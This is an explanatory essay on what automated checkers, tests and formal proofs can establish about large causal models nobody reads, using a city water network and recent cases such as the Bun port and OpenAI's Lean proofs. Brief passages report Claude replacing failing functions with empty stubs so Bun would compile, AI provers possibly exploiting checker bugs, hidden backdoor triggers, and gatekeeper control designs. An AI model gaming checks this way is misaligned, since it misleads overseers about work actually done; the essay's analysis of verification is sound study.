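D is the detailed model, S is the summary, u stands for the background conditions, such as the weather and the state of the pipes, and i is an intervention. The functions τ, τ′ and ω translate outcomes, conditions and interventions into the terms of the summary. To test a shutdown of pump 7, the engineer could switch it off in the detailed model, compute the state of every tap, and count the affected homes in each district. Or she could switch off pump 7 in the summary and read off the result. The two answers must agree for all background conditions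 and all interventions that the models allow. If the models give probabilities, the two distributions must be the same.

Some interventions have no counterpart in the summary. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that this happens in any nontrivial abstraction. For example, closing the valve on one street changes only part of a district's pressure, so the district model can't represent it. Conversely, some changes to the summary don't make sense because, as *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) explains, some of its variables are not logically independent. Beckers and colleagues point out that it is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature in the ideal gas law while pressure and volume stay the same. A guarantee about the summary therefore covers only a stated list of interventions, and the engineer should check that hers is on it.

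One change in the summary can also stand for many different changes in the city. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F, which could in theory mean heating one corner and freezing the rest. In a district of 10,000 homes, "pressure falls by a fifth" could mean slightly weaker flow everywhere, with no contamination, or it could mean that 2,000 homes lose all pressure. If one in ten of those 2,000 has a leaking pipe, and the leak hypothesis is right, about 200 × 0.2 = 40 homes will get contaminated water. Beckers and colleagues weight each possible way of carrying out a change by how likely it is. Someone who knows how the city's operators reduce pressure has to supply those weights.

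### What an approximate match allows

Beckers and colleagues think that scientific summaries are generally approximate. Their main example is a model of the El Niño climate pattern that other researchers learned from wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific. The model reduced these measurements to two variables, and its predictions were informative but did not exactly match the detailed outcomes.

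They measure the mismatch by a number α, the largest difference between the two sides of the equation over all allowed interventions and background conditions. Suppose the difference is measured in the share of households that fall ill, and α is 0.005. If the summary predicts 0.012 for a shutdown, the detailed model can't predict more than 0.017, which is below the council's limit of 0.02, so the council can approve the shutdown. If the summary predicts 0.017, the detailed model's prediction could be as high as 0.022, and someone has to check it.

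Another version of the measure averages the difference over background conditions, and it supports a much weaker conclusion. A summary that is exactly right in 99 weeks out of 100 and wrong about half of all households in the remaining week has an average error of just 0.005. Beckers and colleagues observe that abstractions are often meant to leave out rare cases. That suits most of science, but a council that worries about a rare disaster needs the worst-case version, or at least their third version, which limits the probability of a serious error.

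The measure also depends on which differences count. Beckers and colleagues let the user decide, and she may give no weight to variables that don't interest her. If the city's measure counts only the total number of illnesses, the summary can match well and still be badly wrong about the hospital. α compares the summary with the detailed model, not with the city, so a summary that leaves out chlorine may match perfectly if the detailed model leaves it out too.

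Someone also has to find α. Bengio and colleagues expect to need a formal treatment of abstraction eventually, but they left it outside the scope of the 2026 paper. Running both models under a sample of conditions can show that a proposed α is too small, but it can't rule out a worse case among the untested conditions. Ruling that out would take a proof covering every condition, and no person could work through such a proof by hand for a city with a million nodes.

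## What can automated checkers establish about a hypothesis nobody has read?

A computer can check a proof that is far too long for any person to follow, so people can still audit some claims about a hypothesis that nobody has read. The weakest checks show only that the hypothesis is properly written, and the strongest prove an upper limit on the probability of harm under that hypothesis. None of them shows that the hypothesis or the specification fits the real city.

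| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness and consistency | The hypothesis and the rules of its language | A list of errors, or none | A wrong rule passes if it is properly written |
| Tests against data and known laws | The hypothesis, with records or laws such as the conservation of mass | A pass or a fail on each test | No test covers a situation without records or laws |
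| Search for counterexamples | The hypothesis and a property it should have | A case that breaks the property, or nothing so far | The search may miss a case that exists |
| Proof of a bound | The hypothesis, a specification and usually a certificate | A confirmed upper limit on the probability of harm under the hypothesis | The proof may be too large to find or to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of verifying AI systems on a similar scale, from 0 to 10. Fixed tests reach level 2 at most, and automated searches for failures reach levels 3 to 5. From level 6, the search would eventually cover every possible input, and at level 8 a formula also gives the share that remains uncovered after a given time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Formal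 proofs don't need level 10, because people only have to understand the program that checks the proof.

### Properly written hypotheses

A program can confirm that the city's million-node graph has no loops, that every arrow starts at a node that exists, and that every mechanism gives a probability between 0 and 1 for each combination of causes. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the file. The program would catch a missing row in a table, but it would not notice if someone had typed 0.02 instead of 0.2 for contamination. *Community standards to facilitate development and address challenges in metabolic modeling* makes the same point about metabolic models, warning that valid syntax does not imply that a model computes correctly or makes biological sense.

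A stricter language lets the program catch more errors. If every quantity must have a unit, the program can reject a rule that adds a pressure to a flow rate. If every pipe must be listed with the junctions it connects, the program can also check that no more water leaves a junction than enters it.

### Tests on thousands of metabolic models

Biologists already run such tests on large explicit models. A genome-scale metabolic model lists the chemical reactions that an organism's genes make possible, often thousands of them, and researchers use it to predict, for example, whether a bacterium will grow on a given diet. *MEMOTE for standardized genome-scale metabolic model testing* (Lieven, Beber and colleagues, 2020) presents automated tests of these models' labels, basic components, growth and conservation of matter.

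The conservation tests can find errors that can't be seen in any single entry. Suppose one reaction turns A into B, and another turns A into B and C. Each looks reasonable alone, but if both conserve mass, C must have zero mass. Errors of this kind can let a model cell produce its energy carriers from nothing.

Lieven and colleagues ran the tests on 10,780 models from seven collections. About 70 per cent of the hand-built models from published papers had at least one substance whose reactions did not balance, while most models from recent automated pipelines were consistent. An expert has to interpret other results. About 15 per cent of reactions had no rule linking them to genes, but some reactions happen without any gene's help. In two collections, about 30 per cent of reactions could not run under any conditions, but Lieven and colleagues do not regard this alone as a sign of low quality.

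MEMOTE also condenses its results into a score, which researchers have since used as a target. *BiGG Models 2020* reports that the average score in a database of 108 models rose from 40 to 58 per cent in one file format and from 66 to 73 per cent in another, largely because of better labels. Better labels make a model easier to reuse, but they don't improve its predictions. *Whole‐genome sequencing and genome‐scale metabolic modeling of Chromohalobacter canadensis 85B* describes rerunning the tests after each round of manual corrections to get the highest possible score. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it makes the final score weaker evidence about the mistakes the tests can't find. Passing a checker would likewise be weaker evidence if the sampler had been rewarded for passing it during training.

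Testing a hypothesis against data is also limited by what data exist. Researchers often compare a model's predictions with the growth of real bacteria, but *Mechanistic models of microbial community metabolism* points out that they can't do this for species that are hard to grow alone in a laboratory. Similarly, if the city has never shut down its largest pumping station, it has no record of a shutdown to compare with a model's predictions. In 2023, *Adapting modeling and simulation credibility standards to computational systems biology* still found no standard in the field for deciding when a model is credible.

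### Looking for a counterexample

If the engineer can state a property the city's model should have, software can search for a case that violates it. For example, she might require that adding a leak never lowers the risk of contamination. The software then generates thousands of possible states of the city, adds a leak to each, and compares the risk before and after. A single case in which the risk falls reveals a fault, and she can read that case even though she can't read the model. A fuzzer, which tests software with large numbers of unusual inputs, can also use the results of earlier inputs to choose the next one.

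A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Suppose a faulty rule applies only when 40 particular valves are all shut, and the software sets each valve at random. It will reach the fault about once in a trillion (2⁴⁰) attempts, which would take almost two weeks at a million attempts a second. A search program that can read the rule's condition could shut all 40 valves on its first attempt, so this fault is easier to find in an explicit hypothesis than in a model that people can only query.

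That advantage disappears if someone has designed the condition to be hard to solve. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an attacker can give an AI model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. They also point out that ChatGPT's users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation beforehand.

### Half a million lines under test

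A recent software project shows how much tests can establish when no one reads all the code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, used the AI company Anthropic's Claude models to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was already using the Rust version.

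One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. After 11 days, the new version passed the whole test suite on every platform, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. The same suite worked for both versions because the tests were in a third language, TypeScript. On one Linux system, the suite compared expected with actual behaviour 1,386,826 times. AI reviewers examined the code and Sumner read a lot of it, but the change added about a million lines, far more than one person could read carefully in 11 days.

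The port still introduced 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program, but Rust left it out of the version for users, which failed in some cases even though the developers' version worked. Another regression came from a temporary value that nobody had replaced. It reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that. After the port, fuzzers ran the parts of Bun that read code and data files 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

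The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, is a stronger check for a narrow class of faults. It rejects ordinary Rust code that uses memory after releasing it, a common cause of crashes in the old Bun, whether or not any test covers the case. Programmers must mark the exceptions as "unsafe", and about 4 per cent of the new code was marked this way.

A system can satisfy a check without doing the work, though. When Sumner asked Claude to get every part of Bun to compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. A sampler could similarly remove contradictions from a hypothesis by leaving out the mechanisms that cause them.

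Bun's tests could also compare the new version with the old one, which supplied an answer for almost any input. To check a hypothesis about the city, its engineers have records of what happened, but nothing that gives the right answer for a shutdown they have never tried. Even for Bun, matching the old version did not always mean being correct, because the last Zig release had 128 bugs that the new version fixes.

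### Why a small checker can be enough

A proof can cover every case, including those nobody has tested. Any method can be used to find the proof, even a neural network that nobody understands, as long as it produces a certificate that lists the proof's steps. The checker then confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, "valve 12 is open or valve 7 is open" and "valve 12 is shut or valve 7 is open" together imply that valve 7 is open. If such steps lead from the city's 1,000 safety rules to a contradiction, no setting of the valves satisfies all the rules.

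A sound checker will reject any invalid proof, even if the search program that produced it has a bug or someone has tampered with it. People therefore need to trust the checker and the computer it runs on, but not the search program. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. An engineer could read those in an hour or two.

*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) describes an extreme example, a proof too long for anyone to read. The problem is whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule and colleagues found such a division for n = 7,824, which a computer can check in a second, and proved that none exists for n = 7,825, which meant ruling out all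 2⁷⁸²⁵ divisions. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, about as much as 200 million one-megabyte books. They also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct and check the proof.

Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information". The result can be audited even though no one can inspect the proof, but the proof gives people no insight into why the limit is 7,825.

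Proofs about ordinary programs can also be much longer than the programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system), meets its specification. The proof had about 200,000 lines for about 8,700 lines of C code, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. At that ratio, the 2,060 lines of rules and exceptions in the city's template would need about 47,000 lines of proof, and the graph of a million lines would need 23 million. These estimates are rough, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does, and a limit on one risk is a narrower claim. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI systems may be able to take over much of this work.

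### Turning a causal graph into a count

To prove a limit on the risk of illness, a checker has to confirm a sum of probabilities. Weighted model counting expresses such a sum in logic. It starts with a formula about true-or-false variables. A "model" in this sense is a setting of all the variables that makes the formula true. Each variable x has a weight w(x) for "true" and 1 − w(x) for "false". The weight of a model is the product of the weights of its values, and the weighted count adds up the weights of all the models:

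count(F, w) = Σ (over models of F) ∏ (over variables x) [w(x) if x is true, 1 − w(x) if x is false]

To encode the town's backflow hypothesis, the engineer gives each random choice its own variable. L means that a pipe leaks and has weight 0.1. B means that low pressure would let dirty water in and has weight 0.2. S means that contaminated water would make people ill and has weight 0.5. With the pump off, residents fall ill exactly when B and S are both true. The formula "B and S" has two models, because L can be true or false:

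0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10

Under the leak hypothesis, the formula is "L and B and S". Only the first of these models satisfies it, so the count is 0.01. Larger graphs also need variables for the nodes and rules that derive each node's value from the random choices.

The same method can average over hypotheses. If a variable H, with weight 0.7, is true when the leak hypothesis holds, the formula becomes "(H and L and B and S) or (not H and B and S)". Its count is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.037, which is the town's average risk.

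A formula with many variables has too many models to list, so a program rewrites it as a circuit of "and" and "or" steps that meets two conditions. The parts of an "and" share no variables, so the computer can multiply their probabilities. The parts of an "or" are never true together, so it can add them. The formula with H already meets both conditions, because H can't be true and false at once. The computer can then find the count in one pass through the circuit. The certificate has to show that the circuit meets the two conditions and is equivalent to the original formula.

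*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) extends their 2023 paper, which introduced the first formally verified set of tools for this task. An existing program called D4 finds the circuit, and a second program writes the certificate. Users don't have to trust either program, because a checker then tests the certificate. A final program computes the count. Bryant and colleagues proved their versions of the checker and the counting program correct in Lean, a system for writing and checking formal proofs.

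### The sizes reached so far

Bryant and colleagues tested their tools on 180 formulas from a 2022 competition, the largest with about 2.75 million clauses, or individual rules. D4 found circuits for 123 of them within its time limit. The tools fully confirmed 111 of these circuits, each defined by at most a billion clauses. Some proof files were larger than 150 gigabytes.

For these 111, they used a faster checker that they had not proved correct. Fichte and Szeider (2026) later found in *count-catcher* that this checker reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates, which a one-line change fixes. Bryant and colleagues had found a different weakness in another group's checking method, which could accept a false certificate. They had run D4 thousands of times without seeing a wrong result. The errors these two papers report were in the checkers, not in the search program, so it is worth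 proving a checker correct.

Fichte and Szeider's own tool turns a certificate into a theorem in Lean. It confirmed 96 of the same 180 formulas, and 104 when the program that writes certificates had more time. The largest certificate it accepted was 33.9 gigabytes, and it ran out of time on one of 126.9 gigabytes. Fichte and Szeider also proved the number of Latin squares of order 8 (eight-by-eight grids in which every row and column contains each of eight symbols once), which is about 1.09 × 10²⁰. They split the count into parts, and the proof combines 737 certificates totaling 7.9 terabytes. Lean took 90 hours to process it. These counts are unweighted, so the tool doesn't yet certify probabilities like those in the water model.

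Certificates for these counts mean that nobody has to trust D4, but they don't save time. For a typical formula that Fichte and Szeider confirmed, D4 took 3.5 seconds, generating the certificate took about 30 seconds, and checking it took about 16.

The city's model is at or beyond the limit of these tools. Even if its pipes branched like a tree, with a treewidth of 10, exact inference would take about 2 billion steps. A circuit with about as many clauses would be larger than any that Bryant and colleagues fully confirmed.

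### Why certificates can grow exponentially

To keep the parts of an "or" separate, the program has to split the formula into cases. Each variable that connects two regions of the graph can double the number of cases. The circuit can therefore grow exponentially with the treewidth, so this method could not handle the city with a grid of looped mains.

A certificate can also grow much faster than its circuit if it proves the same fact repeatedly. Suppose a circuit has 31 layers, and each layer except the lowest uses the one below it twice. A proof that treats every use separately has to cover 2³⁰, or about a billion, copies of the bottom layer. Bryant and colleagues avoid this by proving a fact about a shared part once and citing it after that. On 50 problems with a lot of sharing, this typically cut the proof to about an eighth of its size.

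Checking a safety limit may not require an exact count. Suppose the formula describes weeks when nobody falls ill, and the certificate shows only that every case in the circuit is also a case of the formula. If the circuit's count is 0.985, the chance that nobody falls ill is at least 0.985, so the chance that someone does is at most 0.015. Bryant and colleagues completed one-sided proofs of this kind for seven of the 12 problems they couldn't fully confirm.

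### A bound from 300 samples

Each certificate covers one hypothesis, but the city's posterior may include a million. The council could draw 300 hypotheses independently from the sampler and require a certificate for each, showing that the risk of illness after a shutdown is at most e. If 1 per cent or more of the sampler's probability lay on hypotheses that would fail this check, the chance that all 300 passed would be at most

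0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

So if all 300 pass, the council can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the sampler's probability lies on hypotheses that would fail. Even if illness were certain under those hypotheses,

averaged risk ≤ e + 0.01 × 1 = e + 0.01.

With e = 0.005, the averaged risk is at most 0.015, which is below the council's limit of 0.02.

As with a random sample of mechanisms, the number of draws needed doesn't depend on how many hypotheses there are. But the council has to count every draw, because the calculation is invalid if it discards a hypothesis that fails and draws another. With one failure among the 300, the upper limit on the share that fail rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. A safe hypothesis also counts as a failure if the software can't find a proof in time, so large hypotheses may fail just because of their size.

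The calculation assumes that the sampler draws from the true posterior. Suppose the town's sampler never found the backflow hypothesis and returned the leak graph every time. All 300 samples would pass with e = 0.01, and the bound would be 0.02, although the true averaged risk is 0.037. If someone could show that the sampler's probability for every set of hypotheses is within d of the correct value, the bound would become e + 0.01 + d. But finding d directly requires the exact posterior, which Deleu and colleagues could compute only for small graphs.

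### Very rare catastrophes

The additional 0.01 makes the bound too weak for very rare catastrophes. Suppose the council will accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance that a shutdown poisons thousands of people. The share of hypotheses that would fail must then be below one in a million, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million certified samples without a failure. At about 50 seconds each, as for Fichte and Szeider's typical formula, one computer would need almost five years. A hundred computers could finish in less than three weeks, so the computing time is manageable for small hypotheses. It is harder to ensure that the sampler matches the posterior to within one in a million, and published tests of neural samplers haven't shown anything near that accuracy.

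Ordinary safety testing has the same limit. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, though this may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Even if other drivers don't change, a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure, so reaching 95 per cent confidence takes 3 million miles without one.

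A program could search for hypotheses that fit the records reasonably well and predict great harm, instead of drawing hypotheses at random. The engineer can then multiply each one's prior by its likelihood and compare the result with the same product for the favoured hypothesis. This comparison doesn't rely on the sampler. In the town, the backflow hypothesis would get three sevenths as much weight as the leak hypothesis, even if the sampler never returned it. The search could still miss a dangerous hypothesis, and for some hypotheses the likelihood is too hard to compute.

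## What must people still read when checkers do the rest?

A checker shows that a result follows from its premises, but people still have to establish that the premises are right. The trusted base of a checked result is everything that must be right for the result to mean what it is supposed to mean. For a claim about the city's water, the specification and the checker are short enough to read, but the assumptions about the city can run to hundreds of thousands of lines. Reading those assumptions also can't show that they match the real pipes.

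| Part of the trusted base | In the water example | A fault that the checker would not report |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "After a shutdown, the risk of illness is at most 0.02" | The limit covers one week, but people fall ill in the next |
| Definitions | What counts as illness | The records count only hospital cases |
| Assumptions about the environment | Operators restart the pump within a week | They leave it off for a month |
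| Checker and its hardware | The program that accepts the proof | It accepts an invalid step |
| Fit between hypothesis and world | Contamination requires a leak | Dirty water also flows back out of buildings |

### When "illness" means a hospital case

Suppose the town's records of illness come from its hospital, and only one outbreak in 20 puts anyone in hospital. The sampler would learn that contaminated water leads to "illness" with probability 0.025 instead of 0.5. The averaged risk after a shutdown would then be

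0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.025 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.00185.

A certificate could prove, with every step valid, that this figure is less than a tenth of the council's limit of 0.02. The risk that residents actually fall ill would still be 0.037, almost twice the limit. The engineer could find the fault in a minute by reading the hospital's definition of a recorded case. But if that definition is in the hospital's reporting rules, a program that reads only the hypothesis and the specification will miss it.

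The wording of the limit matters too. In a city of 200,000 households, a limit of 0.02 on each household's chance of falling ill allows an average of 4,000 households to fall ill. A limit of 0.02 on the chance that anyone falls ill would forbid almost every shutdown. Both are valid specifications, and only the council can say which one it meant.

A specification can also be true only because its condition is never met. An example is the claim "if the pump is off and the pressure stays normal, nobody falls ill". In the town's model, the pressure is always low when the pump is off, so a checker would accept the claim whether or not the water makes people ill. Software can guard against this by rejecting a specification unless at least one possible case meets its condition.

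A one-letter typo can have the same effect. Bailey (2022), in *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems*, an online discussion of theorem proving at OpenAI, noticed that one formal problem set f(x) equal to bx + a where it should have set g(x). If another line makes f(x) equal to ax + b, then a and b must be equal. If a third line requires them to differ, the assumptions contradict each other, and a checker will accept a proof of anything.

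### Where verified systems failed

Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, read and tested the code of three systems that had machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems run on several computers at once and have to keep their data consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were found in the protocols that the proofs covered.

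So the proofs worked where they applied, and the failures came from assumptions that nobody had proved. Most of these assumptions concerned the boundary between verified and unverified code. That boundary is a small part of the whole, which suggests that people should inspect it closely. The researchers built a testing tool for such boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The city's model has a similar boundary at its gauges and valves. Suppose a gauge reports 14 pounds per square inch (about 1 bar), and the connecting program reads it as 14 bar. The model would then treat a district with low pressure as having far too much. A test with one real gauge would reveal the error, but no proof about the model would.

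Proof checkers have bugs too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a widely used proof checker. The fast, unproved counting checker described earlier is another example. A bug will rarely affect an honest proof, but an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof may find and exploit it. Running the proof through a second checker, written by other people, makes this much harder. Lean lets a user leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry" or add an unproved axiom, so a program has to list any gaps and axioms before anyone relies on the result.

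The certificate also has to refer to the right model. If the city updates its model in March, a proof about the February version doesn't cover the new one. A digital fingerprint of the file can show which version a certificate covers, but not whether that version matches the actual pipes.

### A proof in Lean and another in English

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It published a paper in English and a formal proof in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper.

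The researchers first show how this can happen with a small example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave an AI model a faulty argument that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted the proof, but a reader who took this as confirmation of the English argument would have been wrong.

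In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds the size of a solution using four additional derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. A second bound differs in both its formula and its proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they say the paper's intermediate steps need ordinary peer review. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

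This is a milder failure than a wrong definition of illness, because the headline statement still holds. It matters most to people who want to use the explanation. Suppose the city's council receives a certificate that a shutdown is safe, along with an English report in which the northern mains play no part in the risk. The certificate may rest on a different argument from the one in the report. If the operators stop maintaining those mains because of the report, they are relying on a claim that nobody has checked.

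Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical English faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, because someone has to resolve the ambiguities. Their argument is about a method that would work for every text, so it doesn't prevent a person from comparing one formal statement with one sentence, which is what a reader who cares only about the final result still has to do.

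### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased AI model wrote most of them. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and chose the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

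OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify conditions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

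Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which make up more than half of the total. A person must read every line of those proofs, and some are very hard to read. One senior mathematician found the paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

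A Lean proof saves most of this reading. An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented ten results on long-standing problems in August, each with a formal proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader who only wants to know whether the results are true can check twelve formal statements instead of reading all 249 pages. However, those statements were listed as "agent-reviewed", so AI systems rather than people had done the reviewing, which Lean can't do.

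Even when a formal statement is correct, Lean does not establish whether the result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes. Outsiders also can't check a result if they have neither the proof nor its formal statement. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

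Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what a whole number is, so a formal statement about whole numbers can't be wrong about the world in the way a statement about illness can.

### Does a proof only move the difficulty?

Critics of Dalrymple and colleagues' plan for guaranteed safe AI object that, when it is used in the physical world, someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." He describes four levels (the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality) and sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between them. He would rather have people list the dangers and ask directly why each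 one would or wouldn't be a problem.

Other critics point to the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to prove that certain programming errors would not make its software fail. The proof did not cover the parachute or the weather. These critics cite an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in a Mars mission. If that is right, even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

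Defenders reply that the model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen. It can leave out things that reduce harm, but not things that cause it. If the town's hypothesis omits chlorine, its limit on illness is higher than it needs to be but still valid. If it omits backflow, the certificate will put the risk at 0.01 when the true figure may be 0.10. People therefore need to concentrate on looking for missing causes. This is less work than checking every number, but missing causes are also the faults that readers find hardest to notice.

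They also reply that explicit assumptions can be challenged and monitored. Any approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and those that are written down are easier to dispute. During a shutdown, a program can monitor the gauges and restart the pump if the pressure leaves the range the model predicts. The defenders suggest a related design in which the proof has to show only that a simpler backup system can still take over. The engineer would then have to establish that the pump restarts reliably, which she can test, and would rely much less on the model of the city.

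The guarantee is conditional and the monitor tests its conditions, so one critic is mistaken to say that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But monitoring helps only if the warning arrives before the harm. A pressure gauge responds within seconds, but a laboratory test for bacteria takes about a day, and by then people have drunk the water. Of the town's two central assumptions, the operators could monitor the one about pressure in time but not the one about how contamination happens.

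The two sides also disagree about a proposal to equip DNA synthesis machines with proofs that they can't produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders propose a narrower test of whether any protein from a new virus could help it enter a human cell. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating the whole body. This simplification shows why exact prediction is the wrong standard. However, the test covers only one route to harm, because someone could use the same machine to make DNA and then insert it into cells by other means.

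The critics are right on the central point, that a proof doesn't establish that its model fits the world. For a subject as poorly understood as the effects of new DNA, most of the difficulty is in the model. But a cautious model can be enough, as the defenders say, and an explicit assumption gives opponents something definite to attack. Hatfield-Dodds's alternative also needs a list of assumptions about the world, because anyone who asks why a danger wouldn't arise has to state them. A proof also shows that the conclusion follows from those assumptions.

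The defenders also think the approach suits fields with solid science, such as electricity grids, but not chatbots or outcomes that depend on what particular people choose. A city's water supply includes both pumps, which the science describes well, and households, whose water use depends on people's choices.

### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt so far to build tools for this approach, the Safeguarded AI programme. Its original plan came from David Dalrymple, who was also lead author on the guaranteed safe AI paper. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only if a proof showed that the other AI's actions met a specification. Because the proof relies on mathematical models of the real world, Dalrymple required teams of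 people to audit those models, which would be written in a language that people could understand. This corresponds to the third level of the ladder of world models.

Nora Ammann, who has since taken over as programme director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026), that the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning branch and moved the £18 million set aside for it to mathematical tools. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with computer security, and is due to end in late 2027.

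| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Show that a gatekeeper can make powerful AI safe to use | Make proof and modelling fast enough for AI-written systems |
| Machine-learning branch | One large research effort | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| First applications | Fields such as electricity grids and clinical trials | Computer security |
| What people audit | The mathematical models of the world | Specifications and the assumptions around them |

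Under the new plan, formal models and proofs may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Current tools store models and proofs as text files, which suits human authors. ARIA wants to store them as linked objects in a database that many AI agents can search and change at once. If an agent added a pipe to the city's model, for example, the database could reject the change unless a proof showed that the limit on illness still held. It would recheck only what the new pipe affected. Every stored theorem would be true as long as the checker and its axioms were sound.

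Nobody would read such a database from beginning to end. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof becomes automatic, and says people should direct their audits there. The planned tools would search for hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples, and show them to a person, who would then decide. These are research goals, and the plan reports no case of a small team auditing a large model this way.

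The shift suits computer security well. There, the proof is about the code, so nobody has to trust the code, and the assumptions concern things like how the processor behaves. In the water example, the hypothesis itself is an assumption, because a proof that illness stays below 0.02 takes all of the city's rules and facts as premises. If people audit "the surrounding assumptions", they still have to audit the hypothesis, and the new plan only spares them from checking the proof. The plan does list water and wastewater operations among its possible applications.

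Ammann comes close to acknowledging this difference when she writes that, for scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and climate, verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is worth checking, but the leak and backflow hypotheses are each consistent, and at most one of them is right about contamination.

The plan also raises two questions that a checker can't settle. The first is who writes the specification, since choosing a limit on risk affects other people. ARIA wants methods that let those people deliberate over acceptable risks. The second is how a regulator can know that a proof refers to the system it is examining.

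### How long the specification gets

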